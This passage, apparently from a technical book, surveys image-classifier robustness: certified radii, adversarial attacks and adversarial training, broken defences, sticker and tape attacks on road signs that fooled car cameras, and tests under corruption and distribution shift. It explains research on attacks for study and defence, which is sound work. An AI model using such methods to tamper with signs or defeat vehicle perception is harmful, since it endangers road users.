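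$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With $\sigma$ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. Cohen and colleagues proved that these probabilities alone can't guarantee a larger radius. A computer can only estimate the probabilities from repeated runs, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, and each image takes a lot of computing.

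Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a guarantee at the chosen radius. The table compares the 2019 smoothing results with LipNeXt, a family of networks with $L$ = 1 from Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*:

| Method | Test images | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, 2019 | ImageNet | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
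| Smoothing, 2019 | ImageNet | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | ImageNet | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |

Smoothing has improved since 2019. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues certified 71% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5 by using an image generator to remove the noise before classifying them. LipNeXt's ImageNet results are lower, but its guarantee is certain and needs only one run of the network. Its largest version has two billion weights, and accuracy was still rising with size.

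These radii are small. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker working within a radius of 1.0 can change one number from 0 to 1, or change all 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 colour image by less than one brightness level out of 255. A 20 by 20 pixel sticker that changes each number beneath it by 0.5 makes a total change of about 17. Shifting the whole picture slightly to one side can also exceed the radius, although it looks harmless to a person.

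A certificate guarantees that a network's answer stays the same for nearby images, not that the answer is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that if a network confidently mistakes a pedestrian for a traffic light, the certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake on every nearby image. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, but measuring it requires labelled test images, and a car on the road has no labels for what it sees.

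## Attack experiments: images altered to cause errors

Most of what researchers know about robustness comes from attacking networks and counting the errors, not from proofs. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. One successful attack proves that a network has this weakness, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that it is robust, because a better attack may exist.

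### The discovery in 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, described such attacks on AlexNet a year after it won the ImageNet contest. Their attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the photograph instead. For an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$ of the attacker's choice, the computer looks for the change $r$ that minimises

$$c\,\lVert r\rVert + \text{loss}(x + r,\ l).$$

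The first term keeps the change small, and the second makes the wrong label more likely. Szegedy and colleagues adjusted $c$ to find a change just large enough to produce that label.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" shows altered photographs, including one of a school bus, that AlexNet all labelled "ostrich". Over 64 images, the typical change to a pixel value was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two brightness levels out of 255. The attack succeeded on every image tested, in every network studied.

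Random changes to an image cause far fewer errors than targeted ones. One small network misclassified every handwritten digit in its training set after targeted changes with a typical size of 0.058. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the digits. The network was robust to almost all changes, and random testing would be very unlikely to find the few that caused errors.

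The altered digits also fooled a slightly larger network 6.6% of the time, although the attack hadn't used that network. That rate is low, but it means an attacker can sometimes succeed without access to the target's weights. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) found single patterns, almost invisible to people, that cause errors on most photographs they are added to. The same pattern often works on several networks, so an accident in one training run can't fully explain the errors.

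### Small changes that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that altered images cause errors because deep networks behave too much like plain weighted sums. This was almost the opposite of a natural guess, which was that the networks are so complicated that their answers jump unpredictably between training images.

Take a unit that adds up $n$ inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and an attacker who can change every input by at most $\varepsilon$. The attacker does best by adding $\varepsilon$ wherever the weight is positive and subtracting it wherever the weight is negative. Every change then pushes the sum the same way. If the average size of a weight is $m$, the sum rises by

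$$\varepsilon\, m\, n.$$

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has $n = 150{,}528$ inputs. If the average weight size is $m = 0.01$ and each input changes by $\varepsilon = 8/255$, or eight brightness levels, in the direction of its weight's sign, the weighted sum rises by about 47. If the changes have random signs, most of them cancel out, and the typical shift is about $\varepsilon\, m \sqrt{n}$, or 0.12, nearly 400 times smaller.

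For comparison, if the pixels of ordinary images varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the sum would typically vary by only about 1. This is a rough guide because real pixels resemble their neighbours, but a shift of 47 would still be very large. The unit in the example is connected to the whole image, whereas a filter in AlexNet's first layer has only 363 inputs, so in a convolutional network the effect has to build up over several layers.

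This explanation led to a very cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method. Backpropagation can calculate how the loss depends on each pixel as easily as on each weight, and the attack moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\ \text{sign}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\right).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits with $\varepsilon$ = 0.25, a large change that still leaves a nearly black-and-white digit readable. A weighted-sum classifier trained to tell threes from sevens went from 1.6% error to 99%. A deeper network misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

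The weighted-sum classifier is good evidence that adversarial examples don't require a complicated network. It is less certain that the same mechanism explains them in deep networks. A network of rectified units consists of many linear pieces joined together, and the strict version of the theory assumes that an image and its altered copy lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found this assumption false. The path from an image to its altered copy crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction. A weighted sum could still be a fair approximation if the slope changes little from one piece to the next.

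The approximation seems to fail for larger changes. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, cites ImageNet tests in which the fast attack caused top-1 error rates of 63% to 69% whether $\varepsilon$ was 2 brightness levels or 32. If the network behaved like a weighted sum, a change sixteen times larger should have caused many more errors.

### The dispute over fragile features

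The arithmetic explains how small changes can have a large effect, but not why networks learn weights that respond to patterns people don't notice. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that these patterns do help distinguish one class of image from another. For example, a faint texture might appear in most photographs of cats but few of dogs. The texture would help a network classify new photographs, but an attacker could reverse it with a tiny change.

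To test this, they altered each CIFAR-10 training picture so that a network gave it a randomly chosen label, and recorded that label as the correct one. A picture that plainly showed a dog might now carry the label "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It got 63% right, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. In a stricter version, they gave every class the label of the next class in the list. A network that relied on the visible object would have been wrong every time, but accuracy was still 44%.

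The visible objects could not have taught the new network the right answers, so the alterations must have carried information about the classes. Critics accepted the results but questioned what they meant. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled a network but taught a new one nothing useful, which shows that some adversarial examples are just bugs. Eric Wallace pointed out that a network can also learn much from unaltered pictures labelled with another network's mistakes. On this view, the new network in Ilyas's experiment was partly copying the old one. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that fragile features account for much of the problem, and had never denied that bugs exist.

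Two later results, both from 2023, make the features look less like hidden properties of the world. Ang Li and colleagues found that the features were of little use to networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in missing parts of a picture, so they may be partly a product of training with labels. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* averaged the changes that attacks on many different networks made to the same image. Much of the noise cancelled out, revealing shapes that people could recognise, such as the outline of a frog. Some of the supposedly invisible patterns may therefore be faint versions of visible ones.

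The dispute bears on whether more data would help. If networks rely on fragile features because those features predict the label, the features will also be useful in more photographs of the same kind, so adding such photographs won't discourage their use. If the errors come from accidental bugs, more examples might make them rarer. Both kinds of adversarial example exist, but nobody has measured their shares in ordinary photographs, so the question remains open.

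### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training changes what the network learns from. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimum over the weights $\theta$ of a maximum over changes:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\ x + \delta,\ y)\right].$$

In the inner part, the computer attacks each image $x$ with label $y$ by looking for the permitted change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The outer part is ordinary gradient descent on the attacked images with their original labels. As the weights improve, old attacks stop working, so the computer has to find new ones at every training step.

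Goodfellow and colleagues had tried a simple form of this by training on digits altered with their fast attack. The training reduced the error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on digits with random noise left the error at 86% to 90%, which fits the arithmetic above, since random changes mostly cancel out.

Mądry and colleagues used a stronger attack that takes many small gradient-sign steps and, after each one, resets any pixel that has exceeded the limit to the nearest allowed value. With a limit of 8/255, their network classified 46% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. To check that the attack was finding nearly the worst change, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around the same image, and the loss always ended at a similar level. This suggests that other attacks which follow gradients wouldn't do much better, though it can't rule out a rare, more harmful change.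 They also found that a network needs to be much larger to resist attacks than to classify ordinary images. Running the attack during training also adds computation, and with the usual ten attack steps, each training step takes about nine times as much arithmetic.

### Why many early defences failed

Many researchers looked for defences that needed less computation. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted that year at a leading machine learning conference. Seven of them hid the gradient without making the network much more robust.

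If a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before passing the image to the network, a slight change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and can't guide an attack, but the network itself is as vulnerable as before. Athalye and colleagues got around such defences by processing the image normally but leaving out the rounding step when they calculated the gradient. Against defences that altered the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random alterations.

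Athalye and colleagues' attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly. On their own, the six kept between 0% and 9% accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training kept 47%, in line with its original claim. Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs that a defence hides its gradient, such as a one-step attack beating an attack with many steps, or an attack failing even when it can change the image without limit.

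Researchers then began to test their defences with attacks designed for them, but often not thoroughly enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more defences whose designers had tested them this way. No single method worked against all thirteen, and the team concluded that strong tests can't be automated.

Other teams tried to detect altered images instead of classifying them correctly. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes an early study in which attackers evaded ten such detectors. It concludes that no current defence is robust in practice, provably robust, and reasonable in the resources it requires. Adversarial training has held up best in tests, but a network trained against one kind of change may not resist another.

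### How far scaling could go

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares defended networks using AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Its main contest uses CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. The scores are best read as upper limits on robust accuracy, because an automatic test can miss attacks that a person would design for a particular network. The scores also depend on the test procedure. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out one of the four attacks and tested a quarter of the images, and its scores were about half a point above the leaderboard's.

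Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether larger networks and more images would solve the problem. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on up to 100 million images from picture generators. They then fitted curves to the results, with this basic form for perfectly realistic generated images:

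$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. Both fractions shrink towards zero as the network and its training set grow, but $E$ remains.

The researchers used the curves to choose a better balance between network size and amount of data. Their best network reached a robust accuracy of 73.71%, about three points above the earlier result they compared it with. On unaltered images it scored 93.68%, while the best ordinary networks score nearly 100%. Training it to classify pictures only 32 pixels wide took more than 10²¹ FLOPs, about 2,000 times as many as training AlexNet.

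According to the fitted curves, robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and reaching human level would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs. That is roughly a billion times the compute used for the study's best network, and would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of the time. An extrapolation over nine powers of ten can't be precise, and this one assumes that methods stay the same, but it is still strong evidence that scaling the current method alone is impractical.

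Three team members and GPT-4, a commercial model from OpenAI, then classified the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, on which the attack had fooled the team's network. If people classified the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. Some altered pictures seemed to show no clear object, and others clearly showed an object of the wrong class.

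By the team's own rule, 727 attacked images, or 7.3%, were invalid because too few of the four labellers had given the original label. The common summary that a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their label is therefore a little too strong. The average human error was 9.5%, but people also make mistakes on unaltered pictures this small. Their accuracy on the originals of the 2,629 images was roughly 89%, about 25 points higher than on the attacked versions, so around three of the 9.5 points would have been there without any attack.

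These numbers are rough because they come from only three people, all from the research team. The finding still matters for the proof that accuracy and robustness can conflict. That proof assumed that a permitted change can make one class look like another, which seemed doubtful for photographs but is apparently true for some tiny pictures and changes of 8/255.

Progress since 2024 has been slow. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists a robust accuracy of 75.28% as the CIFAR-10 record, from a 2024 method by Sajjad Amini and colleagues that modifies a network after training. Bunzel also notes that no model on the leaderboard was newer than 2024. (*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' network first, perhaps because it uses an older copy of the list.)

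### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Bunzel compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones on unaltered images. These are his averages for three of the four tests:

| Test images and permitted change | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Gap to the best ordinary network | Gap to ordinary networks of the same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 points | 7.9 points |
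| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

Both gaps compare accuracy on unaltered images. The last column is the fairer measure of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary networks often have newer designs and extra training data. It covers only the robust networks for which Bunzel found a published score for exactly the same design. Those scores come from different training recipes, which can change accuracy by several points, so the gaps are approximate.

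The averages also include many older networks. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the network with the record for robustness scores 93.6% and the best ordinary network 99.5%, so the robust network makes about thirteen times as many mistakes. For a car's camera, which records far more ordinary scenes than attacks, the added robustness may not be worth the extra mistakes.

In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how often small random changes to an image altered the answers of 229 networks. In most cases, adversarial training improved robustness to both random and deliberate changes more than methods designed for random changes did, though those methods kept more accuracy on unaltered images. The random changes stayed within small limits, unlike those caused by snow or fog, which need separate tests.

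### Do robust networks classify as people do?

A network that ignores image changes people can't see might also categorize pictures more like people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this with four robust ImageNet networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used a picture generator to make 1,008 images on which two of the networks confidently disagreed, for example with one answering "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two answers.

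Each network agreed with people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images designed to make it disagree with another network. The majority choice of other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The network figures look worse than they are because the two networks in a pair always disagreed and each person had to side with one of them, so the pair's average had to be 50%. Still, no network stood out, whereas in a simulation, a network that shared people's categories scored about 86%.

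A comparison with 17 other robust networks, which were not used to make the images, avoids this problem. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The more robust networks did not agree with people more often. Reznik and colleagues tested only robust networks, so their results don't show whether ordinary ones would agree with people more or less often. Adversarial training controls a network's answers only near the training images, and the images in this experiment could be far from any of those.

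### Altered road signs

The attacks described so far change the numbers in an image file, which someone at the roadside can't do. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues instead altered a real stop sign with black and white stickers designed to work from many distances and angles. A network trained on American road signs classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every photograph taken from a set of fixed positions, and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from an approaching car. The network only had to classify the sign, not find it in the scene.

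Jiajun Lu and colleagues at the University of Illinois had objected to early versions of this work in 2017. They filmed printed stop signs with adversarial changes from a moving car and found that a detector still recognised most of them, because a change that works at one distance and angle often fails at another. They also reported that the stickered signs did not fool two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Eykholt's group responded with new stickers designed for YOLO, which hid a stop sign in more than half of the frames filmed outdoors. Varying distances and angles make an attack harder, but attackers can overcome much of this difficulty by designing for them.

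Attacks on a single network are weak evidence of how a complete car will behave, and tests on commercial vehicles have given mixed results. In 2020 the security company McAfee lengthened the middle stroke of the 3 on a 35 mph sign with a strip of black tape. The camera systems in two Teslas from 2016 read it as 85 mph, and the cruise control began to speed up. A newer version of the camera did not make the mistake.

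In 2025 Ningfei Wang and colleagues tried published attacks on the sign recognition of several commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time on one function of one car, but most did much worse than the original papers suggested. One likely reason is that many cars keep a recognised sign in memory until they have driven past it. To hide a stop sign from such a car, an attacker has to prevent the car from recognising it at any point during the approach.

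Suppose an attack fools 85% of frames, the car takes 20 readings, and errors in different frames are independent. The chance that the car never reads the sign correctly is then 0.85²⁰, or about 4%. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real chance would be higher, but still well below 85%. Remembering earlier readings could also make it easier to plant a false sign, because one wrong reading might be enough.

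## Tests on new, degraded and unusual images

Every driver has to deal with rain, darkness and objects at odd angles, while most will never face a deliberate attack. Testing a network on these conditions shows how well it handles ordinary difficulties. Tests on new photographs can also show how much of the progress on ImageNet came from adapting to its test images.

### ImageNet's test set, rebuilt

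Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made a new test set by repeating the original procedure. They took photographs that people had uploaded to Flickr in about the same period as the originals, and asked at least ten Mechanical Turk workers whether each one showed the named object. They then chose 10,000 images that workers had accepted about as often as the old ones, and removed wrong labels by hand. Every network did worse on the new images. These are top-1 accuracies:

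| Network | Original images | New images | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet, 2018 | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 points |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 points |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |

The ranking hardly changed, and a straight line fitted the results well:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2.$$

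A network that scored 80% on the old images would score about 69% on the new ones, and a network that scored 60% would score about 46%. The latest networks lost slightly less accuracy than earlier ones, whereas they should have lost the most if years of tuning had fitted networks to the old test images. Most of the progress was therefore real. Recht and colleagues note that such tuning could still have inflated every network's score by a similar amount.

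The fall in accuracy depended heavily on how the new images were chosen. On the ten images in each class that workers had accepted most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original images. It was 3.2 points lower on images that at least 70% of workers had accepted, and 11.8 points lower on images chosen to match the old acceptance rates. That 14-point range is about as wide as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks after AlexNet.

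*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found a flaw in the matching. Suppose 60% of people would accept a picture as a throne. If ten people judge it, there is a one in six chance that at least eight accept it, which makes the picture look much clearer than it is. Clear pictures can also look doubtful by chance, but the Flickr collection contained far more doubtful pictures than ImageNet, which workers had already filtered. The matching therefore let in too many pictures that were harder than their scores suggested.

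Engstrom and colleagues had 40 people judge each image. They accepted the old images 85.2% of the time on average and the new ones 80.7%, whereas workers in the earlier experiment had accepted the new images slightly more often than the old ones. Correcting for this difference left 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7-point fall unexplained. The slope of the line dropped to 1.01 ± 0.09, so it is no longer clear that better networks lose less accuracy on the new images. Still, they don't lose more, as they would if they had adapted heavily to the old images.

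In 2020 Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues had five trained people classify both sets of images. The people did equally well on both, while every network did worse on the new one, which suggests that harder images don't fully explain the remaining drop in accuracy.

### Noise, blur and weather

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, degraded ImageNet's validation photographs by computer in 15 ways, including noise, motion blur, snow, frost, fog and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. On this test, ImageNet-C, a network's score for each corruption $c$ is its top-1 error added up over the five strengths $s$, as a percentage of AlexNet's:

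$$\text{corruption error}_c = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The average score over all 15 corruptions is 76.7 for ResNet-50 and, by definition, 100 for AlexNet. On unaltered photographs ResNet-50 makes only 55% as many errors as AlexNet (23.9% against 43.5%), so it loses much of its relative advantage when the images are poor. When the scores are converted to ordinary error rates, using the AlexNet rates published with the test, the corruptions add about 35 percentage points to AlexNet's error and 37 to ResNet-50's, so three years of progress had not reduced the accuracy that networks lose on poor images.

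ResNet-50's error rate was 66% of AlexNet's on images with added fog, 78% with snow and 89% with a blur like frosted glass. Training on corrupted images helps, but often only with the corruption used in training. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite an experiment in which training on one type of blur was not enough to handle others, and they discourage researchers from training on the corruptions used in their benchmark.

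Later networks do far better. Meta's DINOv3, from 2025, scores about 20, which means it makes roughly a fifth as many errors as AlexNet on the same degraded pictures. But its training included random blurring and colour changes, so some of the corruptions weren't new to it. Artificial snow is also easier than real snow in one respect, because it falls in front of the scene but doesn't cover the kerbs and lane markings.

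### Unfamiliar angles and rooms

People tend to photograph a chair upright and from the front, so web collections mostly show chairs that way. To avoid this bias, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, paid people to photograph household objects in their own homes. Software on each worker's phone randomly chose one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations, and showed how to hold or place the object. The team kept 50,000 of 95,824 pictures, covering 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On these shared categories, networks from AlexNet to PNASNet scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet.

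Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, argued that part of the fall came from ambiguous labels rather than angles, because many of the pictures show several objects and the networks had to guess which one the label named. He drew boxes around the named objects in 18,574 pictures and gave networks only the contents of the boxes. Accuracy rose by 20 to 30 points, and for bananas from 27% to 70%. But his program had done worse than the original one on whole pictures, so the gain over the published results was only 10 to 15 points. Even if the full 30 points applied to those results, at least 15 points of the fall would remain. A pilot study for ObjectNet found that people were about 95% accurate.

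Computer graphics can isolate the effect of viewing angle by keeping the object and background the same. In 2019 Michael Alcorn and colleagues rotated 3D models of 30 objects. For objects that a network easily recognised in their usual positions, it was wrong in 97% of all possible positions. Many of those positions are rare on a road, but a self-driving car still needs to recognise an overturned lorry.

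### Shape against texture

A cat with the skin of an elephant is still a cat to most people. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 such images by combining the shape of one object with the surface of another. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories, and four networks classified the same pictures:

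| | Answers that matched the shape | Answers that matched the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The table leaves out answers that matched neither, which were common because many of the pictures were hard to recognise.

The team then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless as a clue. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified images by shape 81% of the time. The network's design had not changed, so the earlier preference for texture must have come mainly from the training photographs. Small details alone are enough to classify many ordinary ImageNet images. A network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, without their arrangement, reached 70% top-5 accuracy on these images but 10%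 on the repainted ones.

Training a network only on repainted pictures reduced its top-1 accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both repainted and original pictures, then briefly on the originals alone, gave 76.7%, so a network can rely more on shape without losing accuracy.

In 2025 Tom Burgert and colleagues questioned whether networks rely mainly on texture. Forcing a network to choose between conflicting clues doesn't show how much it needs each one, so they removed shape, texture or colour separately. Convolutional networks depended mostly on local shape, such as short pieces of outline, and newer designs and training methods reduced this dependence. In both experiments, the older networks made too little use of an object's overall form. Scale has also helped. In 2023, when shape and texture conflicted, ViT-22B, a Google vision transformer with 22 billion weights,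 chose the shape in 87% of the answers that matched either one.

### A shortcut in chest X-rays

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the model is meant to learn. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to find pneumonia in X-rays from two American hospital systems. The hospital was a shortcut because 34.2% of the scans from Mount Sinai in New York showed pneumonia, but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health did.

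Performance here means the chance that the network gives a higher score to a random scan with pneumonia than to a random one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. Someone who ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai scan above every scan from the other hospital would get 0.861. A network could do the same, because a separate network trained to recognise the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of scans from both hospitals. Small metal markers that staff place beside the patient can reveal where a scan comes from.

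| Test scans | Score of the network trained at both hospitals |
|---|---|
| Both hospitals mixed | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| National Institutes of Health only | 0.733 |
| Indiana University, not used in training | 0.815 |

The network scored much lower on scans from either hospital alone, where identifying the hospital doesn't help. Zech and colleagues confirmed the cause by choosing training scans so that pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals. The score on new mixed scans was then close to the score in Indiana. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one hospital, the mixed score rose and was significantly higher than the score in Indiana.

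Adding a second hospital's scans to the training data created the shortcut, because identifying the hospital doesn't help a network trained at only one. The extra scans may still have helped with real diagnosis. Networks trained at a single hospital scored 0.725 and 0.756 in Indiana, lower than the combined network's 0.815, although Indiana had only 39 cases and the difference could be chance. An ordinary test set would have hidden the problem, because it would have contained the same mixture of hospitals as the training data.

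Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that many apparently separate failures have this common cause, and that larger datasets don't remove it because a billion photographs of cows will still mostly show grass. This is true if the new photographs come from the same sources as the old ones, but deliberately adding photographs of cows on beaches would weaken the link between cows and grass.

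### Accuracy beyond what the usual score predicts

A network with higher accuracy on ImageNet usually does better on other images too. To find out whether a method adds robustness of its own, researchers subtract the accuracy they would expect anyway. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) defines this difference as effective robustness:

$$\rho = \text{accuracy on shifted images} - \beta(\text{ordinary accuracy}),$$

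where $\beta$ is a curve fitted to standard networks. A positive $\rho$ isn't enough to make a method useful. Suppose a new training method lowers ordinary accuracy from 76% to 70%, and accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet set from 64% to 60%. The line given earlier predicts 57.5% for a network with 70% ordinary accuracy, so effective robustness is +2.5 points, although the network has become worse on both tests. The study therefore also measures how much the method changes accuracy on the shifted images. Of its 204 networks, only a few did well on both measures and none did very well. Robustness to artificial corruptions often didn't carry over to new photographs, and the main thing that helped was training on larger and more varied datasets.

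A year later OpenAI released CLIP, which learns from 400 million pictures with captions from the web. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers and another does the same for a sentence, and training makes the lists similar for pictures and captions that belong together. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with sentences such as "a photo of a dog" for every category and picks the closest, without any training on ImageNet's labels. OpenAI compared it with a ResNet-101 that had the same accuracy on ImageNet:

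| Test images | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| Rebuilt ImageNet set | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |

The line predicts 64.4% accuracy on the rebuilt set for both networks, so CLIP's effective robustness there is 5.7 points and ResNet-101's is about zero. When OpenAI trained a final layer on ImageNet's labels, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points but its average accuracy on the shifted tests fell slightly, which means the gain came from something specific to ImageNet.

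CLIP could recognise an object from one angle and miss it from another. *Objaverse* (2022) tested versions of CLIP on 3D objects, each shown from 12 random angles. Accuracy from a single angle was much lower than the share of objects recognised from at least one of the 12. The gap somewhat overstates CLIP's sensitivity to angle, because 12 attempts would raise the second figure for any imperfect network.

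### Why CLIP did better

CLIP differed from earlier networks in its captions, its training method, and the number and variety of its pictures. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested these differences separately. The researchers recovered the original Flickr captions of more than 460,000 ImageNet photographs and used CLIP's method to train models on the captioned photographs. These models had little of CLIP's robustness. Replacing ImageNet's pictures with a broader Flickr collection changed robustness substantially, and the researchers concluded that the choice of pictures mattered far more than their number, the captions or the training method.

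*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) calls the exact cause of robustness an open question, but its main experiment suggests that training data matters. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on 2.4 million well-chosen labelled images in only 100 categories was about as robust as a CLIP version trained on 400 million images.

CLIP may have done well on these tests because it trained on pictures much like the test images, since a web collection that large contains many sketches and cartoons. In 2023, Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this by taking a similar collection and removing the pictures that most resembled the test images, until the closest remaining matches were no closer than those in ImageNet. When they retrained CLIP on the rest, its accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so the close matches explain only a small part of the gain.

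But removing the closest matches to a sketch of a dog leaves plenty of other sketches in the training data. In a follow-up study, the same group trained CLIP only on natural photographs. This version did much worse on sketches and paintings than a CLIP trained on all styles. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle unfamiliar styles came from training on those styles.

### Fog, night and unknown objects on the road

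In 2019 Claudio Michaelis and colleagues applied ImageNet-C's corruptions to street scenes and everyday photographs. Standard object detectors kept only 30% to 60% of their original scores. Adding repainted copies of the training images to the training set made the detectors considerably more robust.

Real night scenes are at least as difficult. DeepLabv2, a 2016 network that labels every pixel, has an intersection over union of about 70% on the daytime street images of Cityscapes. The same network, trained on Cityscapes, scores under 30% on Dark Zurich, a set of street photographs taken at night. In 2021 Christos Sakaridis and colleagues in Zurich published ACDC, a set of 4,006 labelled street images taken in fog, rain or snow, or at night, which made progress easier to measure.

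Broad pretraining has closed much of this gap. In 2024 Zhixiang Wei and colleagues adapted DINOv2, a predecessor of DINOv3 trained on 142 million unlabelled images, using labelled street images only from Cityscapes. It scored more than 75% on ACDC as a whole and about 70% on the night images. The pretraining images probably included fog and darkness, but the adaptation required no labelled images of foggy streets.

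A pixel-labelling network has to give every pixel one of its known labels, even when an object fits none of them. If its categories don't include animals, it may label a cow in the road as a wall or a person. One remedy is to flag pixels where the network's highest label probability is low. SegmentMeIfYouCan, a 2021 benchmark, tests this on 100 pictures with unexpected objects. When set to catch 95% of the pixels on those objects, this method also flagged 72% of ordinary pixels. By 2024 the best methods had reduced this to about 2%, which is still about 42,000 pixels in a picture as large as those in Cityscapes. Many did so by training on street scenes with objects pasted in from other datasets.

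Detectors that draw boxes around objects had similar trouble. In 2022, Kaican Li and colleagues collected 1,500 difficult driving scenes that together contained more than 30 kinds of object, many of them rare on roads. Detectors trained on large driving datasets were scored on average recall, which measures both whether a detector finds an object and how accurately it draws the box, and they reached at most 12.8%.

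### Are these limits inherent?

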